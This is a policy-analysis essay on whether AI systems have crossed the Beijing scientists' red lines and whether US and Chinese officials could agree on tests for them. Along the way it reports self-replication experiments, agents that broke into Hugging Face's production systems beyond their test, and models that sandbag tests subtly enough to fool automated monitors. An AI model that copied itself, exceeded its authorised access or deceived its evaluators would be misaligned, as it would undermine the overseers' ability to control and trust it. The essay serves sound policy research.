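In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing statement, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed one of the statement's red lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They connected each model to software that let it make plans, type commands into a computer and read the results. They then told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy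 was running at the end.

Llama succeeded in five of its ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model refused the order. In three trials Llama never worked out what copying itself would involve, and in one failed attempt a system shut down the program running its own model.

The researchers needed open-weight models for this experiment. OpenAI's o1, for example, ran only on OpenAI's servers, so any "copy" would have stopped working when the company switched off the original.

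In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in March 2025 with 32 models and a harder task. Each system had to use a password from the researchers to obtain a second virtual computer, move its files there, install the software it needed and start the copy. The researchers deliberately left some of that software off the list they supplied. They gave larger models two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes.

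Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on models from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in seven. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Success rates rose with general ability (correlation about 0.69), which suggests that later models would do better. The team also reported some runs in which a system working on an unrelated task copied itself without being told to.

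### Self-copying: British tests and later results

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on the separate skills that a system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5 percent of attempts across 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60 percent. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages of copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping access to them.

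The AI Security Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself or would try to do so spontaneously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, because models still could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

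Results since then are closer to Fudan's. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into other computers on a test network and set up a working copy there. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. One Qwen model also succeeded in 33 percent, and another in 6 to 19 percent.

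Palisade had deliberately built weaknesses into the target computers. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that a model sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it copied itself would be easy to notice.

The two American models copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. A strong model that sets up a weaker one arguably does not cross the Beijing red line, although the weaker model could still do harm.

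In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread between poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the usual security obstacles. Anthropic expected small models to manage it by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same rate.

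The chief executive of Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2, signed the Beijing statement in 2024. The company has published a model that crosses its own chief executive's red line if these tests count, but not if only success against ordinary security counts.

### Why competent teams disagree

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared the second Fudan study with AISI's tests. They rated both as reasonable measures of self-copying, with some doubt about how fully the studies covered it and how well the results would apply in the real world. They called the overall evidence "speculative" because the results conflicted. They reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating does not account for the 2026 results.

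Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-copying. The table applies four definitions to the main Fudan trials, in which researchers ordered the system to copy itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition comes from the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

| Definition | What counts as self-copying | Do the main Fudan trials count? |
|---|---|---|
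| Beijing statement | Being able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Disputed: people gave the order and, in the second study, a password, but did not help during the run |
| Fudan University | Creating a separate, running copy with the same functions, with no human intervention during the process | Yes |
| AISI | Creating copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so" | No: people gave the order |
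| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Installing a complete copy on "other machines or clusters without human supervision" | Unclear: nobody intervened, but the copies ran on the same physical server |

The Fudan results still bear on the Beijing line, despite the objection that the researchers told the systems to replicate. The line forbids an ability, and a system that can carry out the whole process on command already has most of that ability. The instruction matters more for predicting whether a system would replicate unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that no system had tried to do so in AISI's tests.

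Whether testers assess the whole process or only parts of it also affects the result. Suppose that copying takes four steps and a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each one, independently of the others. It would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the testers made two of the steps trivial by supplying a password and a computer, its success rate would rise to 36 percent. If the model instead had to complete all four steps itself but could make ten attempts without anybody noticing, it would have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator could call the same model incapable, fairly capable or dangerous, depending on which figure the rule used.

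*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) questions whether success rates measure the danger at all. It tested more than 20 AI agents on realistic jobs in which copying themselves could be useful, and measured how often and how severely they did so in an uncontrolled way. It found significant risks under realistic pressures. A rule based on this measure would allow a system that copies itself only when its work requires it, whereas the Beijing wording would prohibit it.

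These disagreements do not follow national borders. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed any of its red lines, four months after a team at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, had found 11 systems that could copy themselves. Palisade's results from California are closer to Fudan's than to AISI's. Scientists in both countries already use similar methods, so American and Chinese officials could probably agree on a test if they wanted to. They would have to decide whether ordering a system to copy itself counts as approval, how much help testers may give and how many successful attempts would cross the line.

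The Beijing signatories asked that methods of testing the red lines be developed before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed". Without an agreed test, it is hard to tell whether systems have already crossed this one.

### Self-improvement under human supervision

The requirement for human approval and assistance also applies to self-improvement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company had said in June that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement.

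Whether this work crosses the line depends on what "approval" and "assistance" mean. Approval might mean that a manager approves a research programme once, or that somebody approves every experiment. A supervisor who had to approve 200 experiments in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, so the approval would be explicit but not well informed.

"Assistance" is even less clear. Someone who writes half the code for a new model certainly assists, but someone who only supplies the computers may also qualify. On the loosest reading, every laboratory complies as long as people choose the goals and pay for the equipment, while on a strict reading, a laboratory breaks the rule if its models do all the research and people only watch.

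Supervision also does not show that a system lacks the forbidden ability. If staff help with every experiment, the laboratory does not learn whether the system needs their help. To find out, it would have to withdraw the help and see how far the system got, which is close to the situation the scientists wanted to prevent. To be safe, such a test would need strict limits on what the system could access and how long it could run.

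Existing tests measure narrower skills than self-improvement. In one, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that models went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to reaching the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a prerequisite for doing original research, but a model that can reproduce results cannot necessarily make a better version of itself.

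Neither government is known to have specified how much human involvement is enough, and their interests might lead them to different answers. If American laboratories automate their research sooner, a strict reading would restrict them more at first, so Chinese negotiators might favour it and American negotiators might argue that supervision is enough. This is a guess about a negotiation that has not begun. Chinese developers would also have reason to resist a strict reading once their own models did more of the research.

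### Did the Hugging Face incident cross the line on cyberattacks?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

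The break-in was a cyberattack, and it was autonomous in the sense relevant to the Beijing red line. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber skills, but the test did not include breaking into a real company.

The line's other condition, "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", is harder to settle. There is no known public estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and the scientists did not specify an amount. If the line applies only to attacks that have caused serious losses, the public evidence does not show that OpenAI's agents crossed it.

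But the scientists wrote "able to", so it is more natural to ask whether the agents could have caused such losses. An AI system that can enter a major technology company's production systems without human direction could plausibly do serious damage there. The incident is therefore good evidence that a system has crossed the Beijing line, but it is not conclusive, because the possible damage depends on what the agents could have changed or deleted once inside.

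Different wording would give a clearer answer. The World Economic Forum paper by Russell and his co-authors gives "breaking into computer systems" as an example of a red line, without requiring that harm result. Under that wording, the agents crossed the line in July. A government that instead used California's SB 53 figure of over $1 billion in damage would probably conclude that the agents had not come close.

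A ban on the ability would also affect defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models interfered with the work. A model that can help investigate an intrusion may also be able to carry one out. Both governments want such tools to defend their own networks, so they have reason to prefer a rule about attacks over a rule about ability.

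### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The July 2025 framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is the most developed Chinese attempt to make red lines testable by a laboratory. It sorts models into three zones. Those in the green zone need only ordinary precautions. A yellow line is an early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it "can trigger" restrictions on developing or releasing the model.

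"Can trigger" leaves the developer some choice, so these red lines work more like the intolerable-risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments than like absolute prohibitions. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which describes the yellow line, also presents it as a way to complement and extend Western policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

None of the models in the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had reached even a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. These models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

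Other Chinese developers have begun to use similar methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) has five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. It sets out an early three-colour framework in which a red rating only delays release. So "red" can mean a permanent ban in the Beijing statement, a possible restriction in Shanghai and a delay at Z.ai.

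### A biological threshold, compared

One of Shanghai's biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To see how close a model is to that line, the framework prescribes standard question sets on biological knowledge and laboratory work. AISI also uses question sets, but it compares models with human experts and studies what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

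The two methods could lead to different verdicts on the same model. AISI found that every frontier model it tested could beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. If the same held for dangerous agents, such a model would have crossed the Shanghai red line by lowering the barriers, even if its written answers alone looked acceptable.

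The Shanghai wording is also stricter than Californian law, which covers "expert-level" help with biological weapons. A model that helps a beginner reach the level of a competent student would lower a barrier without giving expert-level help. But the two sides differ less here than over self-improvement or cyberattacks. Both want to stop the same thing, have accepted the same treaty against biological weapons, and could compare their tests without giving up a capability they want.

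### How consistent is "consistently"?

The Beijing line on deception depends on how often a system misleads the people overseeing it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed seven assessments of strategic deception, more than for any other property they examined. Six suggested that AI systems are capable of it and one suggested that they are not. The reviewers rated the overall evidence as weak but positive. Most of the experiments had strongly guided the models towards deception.

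AISI looked for a more specific form, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could do this when researchers told them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. But AISI had not caught a model doing it during its ordinary tests.

A regulator who asks whether a model can deceive on command would conclude that some models can, but one who waits for repeated, spontaneous deception might conclude that no model has done this yet.

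### Autonomous weapons

Limits on use raise a different problem, because governments have already written definitions that suit their own policies. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed to ban "unacceptable" systems and regulate the rest. It listed five features of an unacceptable system:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
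- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or injures regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Analysts generally read this as requiring all five features at once. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, since they could not call it back. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban would add little.

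The US Defense Department's definition is much broader. Its 2023 directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that senior officials approve most new systems.

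Suppose a drone searches an area for an hour, attacks any tank it recognises and can be called back. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and the Pentagon could approve it. It does not meet the Chinese definition of an unacceptable weapon, because people can stop it and it attacks only certain targets. Campaigners could object that nobody chose the particular tank or checked who was near it. The Global Call's example would forbid weapons without "meaningful human control", which might rule out this drone, depending on what "meaningful" requires.

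The two governments therefore use very different definitions but permit many of the same weapons. They could agree to ban the extreme system that China describes, but the ban would cover almost nothing that either is likely to build.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation did not define social scoring or mass surveillance. The EU has since defined social scoring in detail. Its ban covers systems that judge people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from.

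Much of China's social credit system consists of records on companies, and it has no single national score for each citizen. But courts publicly blacklist people who fail to obey judgments, such as orders to repay a debt, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. A Chinese official could describe this as enforcing a court order with an ordinary database. A European critic could reply that a travel ban has little to do with a debt and that an AI system making such decisions would be social scoring.

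The legal difference is clearer on surveillance. The EU bans police from using real-time biometric identification, with exceptions for threats such as a terrorist attack. Chinese law more broadly permits cameras and identification equipment in public places whenever public security requires them, as long as there are clear signs.

The West is divided too. The United States has no general federal ban on police use of facial recognition, though some cities have restricted it. American rules also allow intelligence agencies to collect foreign communications in bulk for purposes such as fighting terrorism. Beijing would probably call this mass surveillance, and Washington would probably disagree. Both governments could sign a ban on "mass surveillance" without changing what they do, because each could apply the term only to the other's programs.

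### Where the lines match and where they part

The table compares the wording of each limit, the tests for it and the official definitions. For the behaviour lines, "wording" means the scientists' own text.

| Line | Wording | Tests | Official definitions | Would both sides draw it in the same place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Shared by the scientists, but "approval and assistance" is unclear | Results conflict, though teams in both countries use similar methods | No agreed threshold | Possibly, if they agree on a test |
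| Self-improvement | Shared by the scientists, but supervision may or may not be enough | Existing tests cover only some of the skills | No agreed threshold | Unlikely at present |
| Power seeking | Shared by the scientists, but "unduly" has no definition | No agreed measure | No agreed threshold | No |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Shared by the scientists, but "serious" losses have no figure | Tests and a real incident show growing ability | American and Chinese texts describe similar risks without a common limit | Not without an agreed level of harm |
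| Deception of developers | Shared by the scientists, but "consistently" has no figure | Mostly positive results in artificial settings | No agreed threshold | Unlikely at present |
| Help with biological weapons | Close | Methods differ, but both sides could compare results | Both governments accept the same treaty | Probably, at least for help to terrorists |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Close | Neither side can inspect the other | Both governments say that humans must decide | Yes for the final decision, not for the steps before it |
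| Autonomous weapons | Different | Any test would depend on the definition | China's ban is very narrow, and the United States regulates a broad category | Only for extreme systems |
| Social scoring | Shared in the UNESCO text | Officials would have to examine how governments treat people | The EU has a detailed ban, and China defends its credit records | Only in part |
| Mass surveillance | Shared in the UNESCO text | Officials would have to examine how governments treat people | No common definition | No |

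## How far the scientists speak for or influence their governments

Only governments could settle the definitions of the five Beijing red lines and enforce them. Nobody signed the red lines on a government's behalf, but the Chinese signatories had better access to their government than the American signatories had to theirs.

### The Chinese signatories

Xue Lan has the closest ties to policymaking. He is a dean at Tsinghua University and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest report in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025). He also chaired an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Yi Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance, and his institute, Beijing-AISI, appears to test Chinese models for safety. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister.

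Andrew Yao's influence rests on his reputation. He returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities, and his selective computing programme at Tsinghua has trained founders of leading Chinese AI companies. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his work. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were both senior advisers to the scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned before the Seoul summit, and this international role is Zhang's best-documented official one.

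In February 2025 Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad. It did not test models and appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Fu said it had government support, but it was unclear which part of the government provided that support. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in September 2025 that a new international AI organisation, which China had just proposed, would replace CnAISDA.

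The scientists can use these positions to put ideas to officials, but not to commit China to anything. Singer and colleagues call the CnAISDA group a minority in Chinese AI policy, which focuses on development and competitiveness. Much of the research on the group comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank whose president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement.

### The Western signatories

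Apart from the organisers, the three people at US institutions who signed the Beijing red lines were all academics: Stuart Russell and Dawn Song at Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, has more official standing, but it comes from international bodies. He led the report that Yao and Zhang advised on, and he co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which the United States voted against.

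The signatories closest to serving in government did not work for the US or Chinese government. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Ong Chen Hui, an executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, among those who signed in Venice, and Karine Perset of the OECD among those who signed in Oxford. Other prominent signatories, such as Mary Robinson, had left office.

Professors also have less influence on policy in the United States than in China. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. A dialogue among professors is therefore a better way to reach the Chinese government than the American one. The dialogue's organisers have held two of its five meetings in China and none in the United States.

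### How often the same people sign

About three quarters of the Beijing signatories signed again in Venice six months later, and they made up more than half of the Venice list. Eleven people, including three of the organisers' staff, signed all of the first three statements. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists many of the same people, including Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI.

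Repeated signatures show that the same people have held their views for several years, but not that support has spread. The five IDAIS statements and the open letter are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent texts would be. Because the signatories overlap, a government that ignored this group once could also ignore all six texts for the same reason.

### Who accepts an invitation to a safety dialogue

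The organisers of a dialogue on extreme AI risks invite people who take those risks seriously, and people who think the subject is a distraction are likely to decline. This applies to both Chinese and Western scientists, so agreement among those who attend is unsurprising, and most of their colleagues may not share their concerns.

The best test would be to ask random samples of AI researchers in both countries the same questions, but no such survey has been found. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. These were students, not researchers, and someone who expects AI to be good overall can still want to ban self-copying systems.

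In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Concern about extreme risks is therefore common in the field, but only about one in seven of those invited replied, and the survey included no question about the Beijing red lines.

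Prominent researchers in both countries have been less alarmed than the signatories. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. In China, Gao Wen co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe by default. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, however, he described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

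Gao's view matters because, as of Sheehan's writing in 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. He did not sign the first three IDAIS statements. The Chinese leadership was evidently hearing from scientists who disagreed about how urgent the danger was.

### The officials at the Beijing meeting

The strongest evidence of official interest is the session with senior officials in Beijing in March 2024, the day after the scientists finished discussing their statement. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, officials "expressed enthusiasm" about it.

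The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* went further, calling the officials' presence "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* repeated this.

It is reasonable to infer that the Chinese government endorsed the forum, since senior officials would hardly attend a meeting with foreign scientists in Beijing if it disapproved. It is much less certain that the government endorsed the outcomes. The organisers did not name the officials or their ministries, and no Chinese government account of the session has come to light. Officials can also express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, the only executive the press release names as a guest that day, did not sign the statement.

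Senior Chinese officials met the scientists again after the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, but these meetings have not led to a public official statement in favour of the five lines.

### Does closeness to the state make a signature more telling?

The Chinese signatories' ties to their government could support two opposite conclusions. One is that people this well connected would not sign anything Beijing opposed, so their signatures show the state's position. MIRI, a Californian research group whose chief executive signed the Global Call, comes close to this view when it lists warnings by Yao, Xue and Zeng alongside speeches by Xi as signs that China is willing to cooperate.

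The signatories may not be free to disagree with the state, in which case their signatures are weak evidence of what Chinese scientists believe. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues write that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. When Fu announced CnAISDA, she argued that open-source AI can be safer than closed systems because outsiders can find its faults. This contradicted Bengio, with whom she had signed two statements, and it suited Chinese companies that publish their models. She may well believe it, but Beijing would also have wanted her to say it.

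The evidence suggests that Yao is not just repeating the government's position, and that the government has not adopted his. He told the 2024 Shanghai conference, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", which is far blunter than official Chinese texts. And if the government had already adopted his position, CnAISDA would not represent a minority view.

The signatures are better evidence of permission than of commitment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer sees a 20 percent chance that Beijing would accept a ban on self-copying AI. If it would, there is a 90 percent chance that it lets its scientists sign a call for one. If it would not, there is still a 60 percent chance that it lets them sign, because this costs little and gives China a voice abroad. Seeing the signatures should then raise the observer's estimate only slightly:

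(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27 percent

If a government that opposed the ban let its scientists sign only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to about 69 percent. The strength of the signatures as evidence of Beijing's position therefore depends on how readily it stops scientists from signing statements it does not intend to follow. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions, which gave it a reason not to stop them.

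American signatures are simpler to interpret because an American professor can sign almost anything without asking the US government. The signature is therefore good evidence of what the professor thinks, but almost no evidence of the government's position.

### Tracing the wording from text to text

If officials adopted the scientists' ideas, later official texts might use some of their language. The table follows two phrases, one about human control and one about self-copying.

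| Date | Text | Wording | What the text does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | Ethical norms from the committee that Xue chaired | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | States a principle |
| Oct 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | States a principle |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | No system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Calls for a prohibition |
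| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" | Recognises a severe risk |
| Sept 2024 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | "conducting self-replication" and "seeking for external power" | Names a possible future risk |
| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "self-replicating" and "seeking external power" | Names a possible future risk |

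The phrase about human control is the clearest case of a signatory's influence on a Chinese leader's language. Sheehan traces it from the committee's norms to Xi's initiative two years later, and Xi was still using it in Shenzhen in November 2026. But IDAIS cannot have been the source, because Xi's initiative came before the first IDAIS statement. The phrase is also so broad that a government can adopt it without restricting any particular system.

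The Beijing and Seoul texts have a more specific similarity. Both contain the words "explicit human approval", and they appeared only ten weeks apart. The scientists' wording could plausibly have reached the ministers, since the AI Seoul Summit statement refers to the interim edition of the report that Bengio led. However, the evaluation group now called METR had already used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, so the ministers' drafters may have borrowed from the Beijing scientists, from METR or from both. China did not sign the Seoul statement, so the resemblance cannot show that the scientists influenced the Chinese government.

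The first Chinese framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from the national standards committee TC260, lists self-replication and power seeking as the last of its "ethical risks". It does not mention human approval, and it adds the danger of AI becoming self-aware, which the Beijing scientists left out. The 2025 version keeps almost the same list, according to China Daily. Its subjects overlap with the Beijing scientists', but their distinctive wording is missing. The drafters could have found these subjects elsewhere, because Western writing on AI safety circulates freely in China, as AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes.

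A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris in February 2025 comes closest to the scientists' proposals. It calls for scientific agreement on "risks and red lines" and for the ability to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", much as the Beijing scientists had. Some of the same people lead CnAISDA, so the similarity shows that they kept their views but doesn't show that a ministry adopted them. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese version calls only for early warning.

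A phrase shared by scientists and officials does not necessarily show that the scientists influenced policy. "Early warning" is central to the Venice statement of September 2024, and Xi called for AI early warning systems in July 2026. But the Communist Party had already used the term for biological dangers in a major policy document of July 2024, so officials could have taken it from their own disaster planning.

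Translation can make texts look more alike than they are. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official promise of "AI safety" may refer to rogue systems, hacking or politically sensitive content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI still differ fundamentally, although Western researchers increasingly believe they are converging.

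The scientists' list of dangers clearly resembles the official lists, but the official texts do not include the scientists' prohibition. The similar wording is fair evidence that officials and scientists share some concerns. To show that one text led to another, historians would need drafts, minutes or testimony from the people who wrote them.

### Signs of influence on Chinese policy

The actions of Chinese institutions are better evidence of influence than similar wording. After Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, an industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology produced a domestic version. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this as an international idea becoming established in China without a treaty. It is hard to tell how much the scientists who signed the red-line statements contributed,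 because the companies and the ministry had their own reasons to act.

The second framework also recommends concrete controls, such as "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think the framework's main audience is domestic. China released it at a national cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. The domestic focus makes it more likely that the concern is sincere and that technical standards will follow. But Sheehan and Singer do not think the framework lays the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

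Geopolitechs was more sceptical, writing in September 2025 that the government had become cautious about new AI laws and that much of the academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy. The two views are compatible if scientists can get a danger mentioned in official guidance more easily than they can persuade the government to ban something.

### What Pugwash achieved, and how long it took

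In their Beijing statement, the scientists claimed a Cold War precedent, saying that "scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The Pugwash conferences are the best-known example of such coordination among scientists. Twenty-two scientists, including Americans, Soviets and one from China, attended the first in 1957.

Their most useful contribution was technical. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea. The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations, so their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. They did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

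Agreement on anti-missile defences took less time. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that such defences would encourage each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier still supported them in 1967, but in 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty to limit them. The scientists helped to spread the argument, though the cost of the defences probably mattered at least as much, as did satellites that could check compliance.

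Soviet delegates to the Pugwash conferences needed official approval to attend and reported to their government afterwards. This made them unreliable guides to what Soviet scientists privately thought, but it also let arguments from the meetings reach people with power. Chinese scientists could likewise carry arguments for the red lines to their government, even if they are not free to oppose it.

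The American side of the channel is weaker than it was during the Cold War. Jerome Wiesner attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser within weeks. None of the American signatories of the Beijing red lines has a comparable post. The current White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposes international control of AI.

Governments also owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The AI scientists may also have less time. Pugwash's argument about missile defences took eight years to lead to a treaty, while the scientists in London expected criminals to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

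Sheehan draws on a different Cold War example. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear explosions, because an accident on either side would have endangered both. In 2024 he saw no equivalent AI safety technology that Washington and Beijing could share.
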